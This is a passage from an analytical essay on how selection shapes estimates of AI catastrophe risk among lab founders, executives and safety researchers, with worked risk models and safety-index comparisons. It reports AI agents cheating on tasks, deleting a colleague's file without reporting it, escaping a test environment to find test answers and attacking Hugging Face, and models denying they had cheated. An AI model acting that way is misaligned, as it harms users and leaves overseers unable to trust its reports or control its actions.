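If a chief executive can go ahead despite that disagreement, only the chief executive's estimate counts. If the chief executive also founded the company, and was the most optimistic of five people who might have founded it, a harmful act is as likely as if any of the five could act alone. Hiring thousands of thoughtful employees reduces the danger only if their judgement can change the decision.

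The evidence conflicts on whether optimism rises with rank, as it did at NASA. Marks, an AI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", the reverse of what Mills' sources said about executives. Both accounts could be right if Marks meant senior researchers. It would then matter a great deal whether those researchers can stop a project or only advise against it.

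A leader's general estimate of risk also seems to predict particular decisions poorly. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. The same month, Anthropic said its most capable models required no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

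When a company keeps a model internal, outsiders may not see the decision to build and use it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to sell it. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing internally had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Customers and regulators may notice a release, but a handful of people can decide to train a model and use it in-house.

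### Whether insiders simply know more

Defenders of the developers can reply that insiders are better informed. They see unpublished test results, work with models months before anyone else and understand their own safeguards. If that explains their lower estimates, outsiders should move towards the insiders' view.

The reply assumes that inside knowledge is reassuring. Much of the available testimony, including Marks' remark about seniority and the accounts Mills collected, suggests the opposite. If knowledge of the strongest models makes people more worried, deferring to insiders would raise most researchers' estimates of the risk, and the executives' best-informed critics work at their own companies.

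The best evidence for believing company leaders is their record of forecasting AI capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but allowing six to 18 months for what they promised in six would have produced good forecasts.

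Some forecasts were far off. In late 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the full survey, sums up the researchers' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

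In an older analysis, AI Impacts argued that AI experts' predictions of human-level AI were probably decades too early, because optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field. As the argument predicted, people working on general-purpose AI were about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers, though AI Impacts admitted that expertise could also explain the gap. Progress since then has favoured the optimists, so the field may have selected for optimism and the people it selected may still have been closer to the truth. The same could be true of optimists about safety, so evidence of selection isn't enough to show that they are wrong.

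But Todd scored forecasts of capabilities and revenue, and success at those carries over only weakly to forecasts about safety. A chief executive who predicts what AI will do in six months may already have seen an unreleased model do it. Such predictions are also soon proved right or wrong, so leaders can learn from their mistakes, whereas nobody gets repeated practice at predicting catastrophes. And leaders can help make a capability forecast come true by spending more on that capability.

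Some very worried people also did well in Todd's scoring. One of the most accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as it described. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if AI development proceeds at full speed. Anyone who trusts company leaders about safety because they were right about capabilities should trust the AI Futures Project for the same reason.

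Learning from the leaders about capabilities can widen the disagreement about risk. If the academic in the earlier example accepts the founder's 90 percent chance of superintelligence but still considers it just as dangerous, the academic's overall risk estimate rises from 8 percent to 36 percent, far above the founder's 13.5 percent. Many researchers in the AI Impacts surveys are in a similar position, because they estimated the risk while expecting AI to advance much more slowly than it has. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, although some of them may also have learned from it that current methods work better than they feared.

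### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most useful data would be estimates that people gave before choosing their careers. Researchers could ask doctoral students in AI how likely superintelligence is, how likely a catastrophe would be if someone built it, and how much risk would be worth taking. Some years later, they could compare the students who joined frontier companies with those who turned down similar offers. The second premise would be true of staff if those who joined had originally thought catastrophe less likely, given superintelligence, than equally capable classmates who expected equally powerful AI.

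If estimates vary as widely as they did in the AI Impacts survey, such a study would need about 200 people in each group to reliably detect that those who joined a frontier company had put the odds of catastrophe half as high as the others did. If one student in 20 joins, the study would have to start with about 4,000 students. There are too few heads of companies for any statistical analysis, so evidence about them will always depend on individual histories.

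An anonymous survey inside the companies would be quicker. It could record each person's role and ask executives, capability researchers and safety staff the same conditional question. The answers would be much less informative if respondents had to give their names or if their employer collected the responses.

The claim that insiders know more can also be tested. A company could show outside experts its unpublished safety results and record their risk estimates before and after. Better evidence would explain the company's optimism if the experts' estimates fell to match its own, but not if they barely moved.

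Finally, forecasters could compile a record of safety predictions like the one Todd compiled for capabilities. Company leaders, their staff and outsiders could each predict how many AI agents will break out of test environments in the next six months, or how often a new model will deceive its monitors. A leader who repeatedly predicted fewer failures than occurred would deserve less trust about catastrophic risk, even though small failures may be a poor guide to a catastrophe.

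## Founders who think their own lab will be safer than its rivals

Several people have founded AI companies because they feared AI. They reasoned that somebody would build powerful AI anyway, and that it would be less dangerous if they built it than if someone else did. If they are optimists, they are optimistic about their own labs rather than about AI in general.

### How one lab became four

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, which Musk considered the most dangerous competitor. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

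Altman made safety part of the plan from the start. In June he proposed that five people, including Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology, and that researchers' pay shouldn't depend on what they built. In a November message that OpenAI has also published, he promised bylaws requiring the board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity.

Musk's worry about DeepMind was at least partly about power. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Someone could share that worry and still believe that DeepMind could keep its AI under control.

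Anthropic's founders had much the same fear about OpenAI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Anthropic has described its strategy as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, labs focused on safety should be at the frontier. The phrase is from a passage quoted by kouteiheika, an anonymous forum commenter who thinks the bet is a poor excuse.

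Musk left OpenAI and later started xAI, now SpaceXAI. The essay accompanying If Anyone Builds It quotes his explanation from June 2025. He had been dragging his feet because he didn't "want to make Terminator real", but came to think that AI was happening with or without him and that his choice was to be "a spectator or a participant". Musk gave only half of Altman's argument, that AI is inevitable, and didn't claim in that statement that his company would be any safer.

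Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, left to start his own company and made the claim to safety part of its name, Safe Superintelligence. He has warned that natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first unless people program the first human-level AIs correctly.

People who had worked at OpenAI founded all three later companies. Altman had proposed OpenAI so that Google wouldn't be the first to develop advanced AI, and Google is still competing to develop it.

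### What the argument needs

The founders' argument has four premises: someone will build powerful AI whatever the founder does, the danger depends on who builds it first, the founder's lab would be safer than the others, and founding it wouldn't speed up AI enough to cancel the gain in safety.

The claim that AI will happen anyway is more plausible for one founder than for all of them together, because if a single team stays out, the others carry on. But each new lab is another party that any agreement to slow down has to include. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all endorse the option of a pause if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Suppose there is a one in four chance of an agreement that prevents the danger entirely, and a 20 percent risk of catastrophe otherwise. The overall risk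 is then 15 percent. A founder whose entry eliminated the chance of an agreement would raise it to 20 percent, but would overlook this increase if they assumed from the start that AI was inevitable.

Whether it matters who is first depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If every lab would succeed, or every lab would fail, the founder's good intentions make no difference. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies that it doesn't matter who is first. The founder's argument is strongest if the problem is moderately hard, so that a careful lab would solve it and a careless one wouldn't. Even then, a careful winner protects the world only if it can keep its lead or persuade others to copy its methods.

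Founders who claim their lab will be safer are predicting how it will behave years later, under pressures they haven't yet felt. They can easily expect better of themselves than of their rivals, because they know their own intentions and can only guess at their rivals'. Altman's 2015 plan for OpenAI gave the board a veto over dangerous releases. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI stop its leaders from overruling its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, but it now has more than 5,000 employees and public shareholders. Nolan's sources, among them three former employees, described it as struggling at times to keep its safety-conscious culture. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, who worked at both companies, said when he resigned that they cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

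OpenAI's early emails also show how a new lab speeds up the race. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers" and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wanted the company to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people would notice. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This is sensible advice for a business, but if every lab follows it, they will all race harder than the facts justify.

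In January 2016, someone outside OpenAI, whose name is redacted in the released emails, warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, at least for recruitment.

A new lab may speed up AI development less than it appears to. Releasing a product six months sooner brings dangerous AI less than six months closer, because the research would have continued in private. An early release may also alert governments sooner, and the fifth lab in a race probably adds less pressure than the second did. But the fifth lab is also less likely to be first, so the benefit of founding it is smaller too.

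### Working out whether to enter

Suppose that AI built by the existing labs would carry a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, and that a founder's lab would carry only 10 percent. The new lab has a 30 percent chance of being first. But its entry makes everybody hurry, which adds three percentage points to every lab's risk, including its own. The total risk is then

0.7 × 23% + 0.3 × 13% = 20%

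The founder has halved the danger from one lab without changing the total danger to the world. If the new lab is actually no safer than its rivals, that total is 23 percent.

In general, entry changes the total risk by

a − q × g

where a is the number of points that entry adds to everyone's risk, q is the chance that the new lab is first, and g is how many points safer it is than the labs it displaces. The table keeps a at 3 and shows the total risk after entry.

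| New lab's own risk before the extra 3 points | 10% chance of being first | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.5% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| 10% | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| 15% | 22.5% | 21.5% | 20.5% |
| 20%, the same as its rivals | 23% | 23% | 23% |

A very safe lab with little chance of winning makes things worse, because it usually only speeds up its rivals. The founder therefore needs to be both safer and fast, but there is a trade-off between the two. If the lab in the example gives up half its safety advantage to move faster, it must double its chance of being first, from 30 to 60 percent, to break even again.

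Selection makes the founder's estimate of g less trustworthy. Suppose five people could each found such a lab, and each lab would actually be five points safer than the existing ones. With a 30 percent chance of being first, a new lab would still raise the total risk to 21.5 percent. But the five have to guess how much safer their labs would be, and their guesses have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five points. Anyone who guesses more than ten points will think it right to go ahead, and there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of the five will guess that high.

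### When several founders reason alike

The next table extends the example to a series of founders. Each new lab has a 30 percent chance of being first when it enters, which reduces the chances of all the existing labs by the same proportion. Each entry also adds another three percentage points to everyone's risk.

| New labs founded | Chance that one of them is first | Total risk if all are as safe as they think (10%) | Total risk if none is safer (20%) |
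|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 23% |
| 2 | 51% | 20.9% | 26% |
| 3 | 66% | 22.4% | 29% |
| 4 | 76% | 24.4% | 32% |

The risk rises even if every founder is right about their own lab. The third founder mostly displaces labs that are no worse than the old ones were, and half of the chance they take from other labs comes from labs just as safe as their own. But a founder who thinks the earlier newcomers are no better than Google will see a field of 20 percent labs, calculate that entry breaks even, and need only a little extra confidence to go ahead. Anthropic's founders don't seem to have given OpenAI much credit for being founded out of fear of AI.

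These results depend heavily on the assumption that every entrant adds as much pressure as the one before. If each adds half as much as the one before, three new labs that are actually safer cut the total risk to 18.7 percent. Someone who thinks the race was already at full speed before Anthropic or xAI joined can therefore defend those labs' entry, provided they were in fact safer.

### Whether the labs are as safe as they think

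The argument for founding a lab requires only that it be safer, on average, than the labs it displaces, and most labs can meet that standard at once. If four labs each carry a 10 percent risk and a fifth carries 40 percent, the average is 16 percent and four of the five are safer than average. If all the founders think their own lab is the safest, most of them are wrong, which would be overplacement. But they can believe their labs are safer than average without contradicting one another, so outside evidence is needed to determine whether a particular founder was right.

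The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The seven reviewers for the July 2026 edition considered 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test models before release and whether staff can safely report problems. They graded against absolute standards, so every company could have earned an A.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It tests the models themselves, and one of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), each model faces 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та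 Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives the figures for Claude and Grok.

The table covers Google DeepMind, the lab that OpenAI's founders feared, and the companies in the founding story that both sources rate. An overall score of 4 would be an A.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for existential safety | Runs in which its model cheated, December 2026 |
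|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| SpaceXAI | F (0.65) | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic's founders can cite the best overall grade, and OpenAI's can cite the lowest cheating rate. Musk's case is the hardest to defend, and it suggests that fearing AI doesn't make a founder careful. He helped found OpenAI because he feared DeepMind, but his current company does far worse than DeepMind on both measures. The index's reviewers also found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

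The top companies' safety grades differ only slightly. In the worked example, a lab with a 30 percent chance of being first had to halve the risk to justify its entry. OpenAI's lead of about a quarter of a grade point over Google DeepMind can't establish a reduction that large, because nobody knows how to convert grades into probabilities of catastrophe. A company can also outrank its rivals and still be dangerous. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index found that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. In 2026 no company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

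The index depends mostly on what companies choose to publish. Its compilers can't verify the companies' claims and can't always tell bad practice from secrecy, and they acknowledge that a good safety culture is hard to see from outside. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and SpaceXAI did not. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports an objection from Mistral, which came last, that the approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own controls. This may explain part of Mistral's low grade, but a company that publishes its weights can also publish a full safety framework, and the reviewers faulted Mistral for not having one.

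Gray Swan's results don't rely on the companies' word, but they cover a narrower question. Cheating on a storage task is not an attempt to take over the world, though InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Results can also vary widely within one company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. And a good average doesn't rule out a bad incident. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of a test environment to look for the answers to a security test. They belonged to an earlier generation than GPT-6.2, but the incident was still a striking failure for the company that now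 leads the table.

That month, Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most didn't admit it when asked. If every lab's models have the same fault, the labs may be more alike than their founders believe.

The direct test for overplacement would be to ask the head of each lab to rank all the labs on safety, including their own, and compare the answers with independent ratings. It would be better to ask them to estimate how much safer their own lab is than the others, because the case for entering depends on the size of that difference.

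### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which attacks the best-known form of the safer-lab argument. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". It also says that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week and that the share sale raised over $81 billion, the most in history.

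The organisers give more specific reasons. According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), they say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its promise of a unilateral pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a rare coalition, and they disagree about nearly everything else. They include Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but weaker evidence about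 how dangerous its AI is.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed the statement, as did David Krueger, one of the experts who graded the companies for the institute's index. The index had just given Anthropic the highest grade of the nine companies. That grade is consistent with the statement, in which the signers single out Anthropic for claiming to be different. They say that Anthropic isn't safe, but not that its competitors are safer.

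Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, goes further, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Even the safest lab can be the most likely to cause a catastrophe if it is also the most likely to be first. Suppose Anthropic has a 60 percent chance of being first and would then carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, while four rivals each have a 10 percent chance of being first and would carry a 20 percent risk. Anthropic accounts for 6 of the 14 percentage points of total risk, and each rival accounts for 2. Replacing Anthropic with one of the others would still raise the total risk, unless its absence also slowed the race or made a pause easier to arrange.

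### What a careful lab can do from the frontier

Anthropic's defence rests partly on being first and partly on influencing other companies. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it proves that careful development can succeed commercially and AI companies compete on safety. In the worked example, if a new lab added three points to everyone's risk by hurrying them, but cut everyone's risk by three points through better research or higher standards, its entry would leave the risk unchanged even if it was no safer than its rivals and never came first.

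There is some evidence for the founders' view. Many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credit it with solid tests for scheming and with being the most open company in the industry. Some safety research also needs access to the most capable models, and it is mainly the companies that have this access. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could reflect competition on safety. But customers don't want agents that delete their colleagues' files, so the two companies had good commercial reasons to fix the problem anyway. The reviewers were also unimpressed by the industry's research progress and judged its attempts at existential safety "entirely inadequate".

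A lab's influence can also make its rivals less cautious, as would happen if Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause made it easier for them to weaken their own promises.

Anthropic's leaders have used their position to warn politicians. The Future of Life Institute (2025) records that Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two or three years. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that a large part of the company's stated case for leading in AI is that doing so earns it a say in Washington, which it can use to argue for adequate rules. Anthropic has also sometimes put its principles ahead of revenue, as when it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted military use of its model.

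In October 2026, however, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim argues that the draft was much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and might have made it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out some things Anthropic wants, partly because ideas such as Amodei's plan for slowing down were too new. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

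A careful lab that needs tens of billions of dollars has to please investors, who lose money if the government blocks its best model. The revised bill is therefore a fair test of the argument that a careful lab at the frontier can use its influence to make AI policy safer, because a power to stop dangerous releases would apply to Anthropic as well as to the rivals it considers less safe.

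## Whether pessimists select themselves into AI safety work

Many of Anthropic's critics study AI risk for a living and, like founders, are not a random sample of opinion. People who think AI will probably cause a catastrophe have a good reason to work on preventing one, or to fund such work, while those who think the danger is remote will usually do something else. Because people's views of the risk affect which work they choose, safety researchers may overestimate it and builders may underestimate it.

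### How far sorting can separate two groups

Suppose everyone in AI has the same information, and their estimates of catastrophic risk differ only by chance. The typical estimate is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. One standard deviation multiplies or divides those odds by three, so about two thirds of people put the risk between 3.6 and 25 percent. The half with the lower estimates build AI, and the half with the higher estimates work on safety. Each group's average is then 0.8 standard deviations from the typical estimate, so the two averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart.

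| Who does what | Builders' typical estimate | Safety researchers' typical estimate | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half builds, upper half works on safety | 4.4% | 21% | 1.6 |
| The same, but risk estimates only partly decide careers | 6.7% | 15% | 0.8 |
| Only the lowest tenth builds, and only the highest tenth works on safety | 1.6% | 43% | 3.5 |

In the middle row, people's estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with what decides their careers, since pay and talent matter too. Everyone in the table has the same information, so even a gap as wide as 1.6 to 43 percent needn't mean that either side is better informed.

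AI Impacts points out in its analysis of experts' predictions that when a small group splits off from a large one, most of the bias ends up in the small group. If the most worried 5 percent of AI researchers moved into safety work, their average level of worry would be 2.1 standard deviations above the average for the whole field, while that of the other 95 percent would be only 0.1 below it. Frontier developers and safety researchers are both small groups, so this kind of sorting should bias AI researchers as a whole less than it biases either group, though the wider field may also have thought less about the question.

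### What safety researchers believe

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. "Advanced AI" in the table means AI that is better at science than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
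| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce advanced AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from one fellowship, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the differences are large, and the last two rows suggest that safety researchers are optimists about capabilities, much like the founders of frontier companies.

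The least concerned experts also knew the least about safety research. Sixty-three percent of the whole sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Learning about such ideas may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

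Nobody seems to have recorded safety researchers' estimates of AI risk before they entered the field and again some years later. The Harvard event is a very small substitute. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees who knew little about the subject arrived with estimates about as high as those of attendees who knew a lot. The less informed attendees' worry can't have come from long study, which points to selection.

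The event also changed some minds. It consisted of a talk by Nate Soares, a conversation in which the host raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. Afterwards, people with little prior knowledge raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, and people who had read a great deal raised theirs by 3. The ten self-described experts lowered theirs by an average of 4, though only two changed their estimates. Soares co-wrote the study, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with him. Still, the arguments probably made some newcomers more worried.

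### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If the two sides disagreed only because they had heard different arguments, a long discussion should bring them together. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this between June and October 2022 with 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats. The organisers paid bonuses for persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

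The median expert's final estimates were a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster's were 9 percent and 1 percent. The groups disagreed most about AI, and hardly anyone changed their mind.

Selection probably shaped the expert group. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruists often rank AI among the gravest dangers. One reader of the announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A generally gloomy outlook explains that more easily than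 knowledge of AI does.

By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group had given to four AI results that did occur, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
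| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts may have expected rapid progress from technology in general, which would explain why they were closer on AI but further off on hydrogen.

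The two groups were about equally accurate across all the scored questions. Short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the results to date give little reason to trust one side over the other about extinction.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views once they no longer expect to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were, which might happen if most of their friends and colleagues shared their fears.

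### Why the gap stayed open

The Forecasting Research Institute then put 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics together for eight weeks in 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives each group's median estimate of the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation doesn't recover. The worried group's estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

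Lack of effort doesn't explain the stalemate. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90 percent, so they didn't disagree about whether it was coming.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population, the worried group put the risk at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. The two groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began with the many less intelligent species that went extinct because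 humans arrived.

The study's recruitment was itself selective, because the worried participants came through referrals from the effective altruism movement and from staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that also paid for the study. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar complaint about AI Impacts, which has taken money from Open Philanthropy. Funding could bias risk estimates upwards if worried funders prefer worried researchers. However, people who mainly want to get rich would do better to join an AI company, where the financial pressure favours lower estimates.

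Social pressure probably matters too. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a survey of safety researchers run by someone who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It suggests that some respondents may have given high risk estimates because they knew the person asking was very worried.

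### When worried people leave

Selection continues after people take a job. Suppose an AI company's staff have the same spread of estimates as the people in the first example, and the most worried tenth resign. The typical estimate among those who remain falls only from 10 percent to 8.2 percent. But the company has lost everyone who put the risk above 31 percent, and they were presumably the most likely to object to a dangerous project.

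Several recent departures fit this pattern. In February 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within days of each other (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, 2026). David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit later that year and argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

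Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. This financial loss makes his stated reasons easier to believe. Coxon hadn't seen the company compromise on safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. He also thought that an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

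The people who leave frontier labs may not be the ones who think the risk is highest. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. Some of them feared losing control of AI, while others objected to military work or thought they could study AI's effects on jobs better from outside. They had known about the dangers when they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they left after losing trust in the companies. If that is typical, the people who stay are those who trust their employer, and their trust resembles the founders' belief that their own lab will be safer than its rivals.

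Other worried people stay in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, wrote that the question of whether things were moving too fast had arisen "for the first time" (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

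Some people who are worried about AI risk still join frontier developers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains why he took a job there in late 2025 despite being "substantially more worried" about misaligned AI than the typical person at the company. He wanted to help design the character of its AI, Claude, and thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He also lists parts of the job that might distort his judgement, including his salary, his shares and being around like-minded colleagues.

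Carlsmith published his views at length before he joined, so outsiders can check whether they change. If they do, outsiders still can't be sure why, because he declined to rule out learning something that would bring him closer to his colleagues' views.

### Whether the two kinds of selection cancel

They can cancel out when opinions are averaged. In the first example, the odds given by equal numbers of builders and safety researchers average to the original 10 percent.

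Pessimists who move into safety work don't offset the optimists' influence over what gets built. Suppose the two most worried of the original five company leaders, who put the risk at 15 and 30 percent, close their companies and become safety researchers. The average of all five estimates is still 12 percent, but the average among the remaining companies is now 5 percent. The leader with the 2 percent estimate goes ahead as before, because the pessimists have no power to block the project, and now hears less disagreement from other builders.

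The two researchers may still do a lot of good. If their work cut the true risk from 12 percent to 6, everyone would be safer, even though the remaining risk would be twice the 3 percent the five were willing to accept. They might also persuade a government to step in. If they overestimate the danger while they can only advise, they waste effort and perhaps alarm people unnecessarily. The same mistake would do more damage if they could stop a beneficial project.

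### How to combine the estimates

Averaging estimates makes sense only if they cover the same harm and the same period. In the 2023 study, the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 100 for extinction or collapse by 2100, but by only a third for a wider set of harms over a thousand years.

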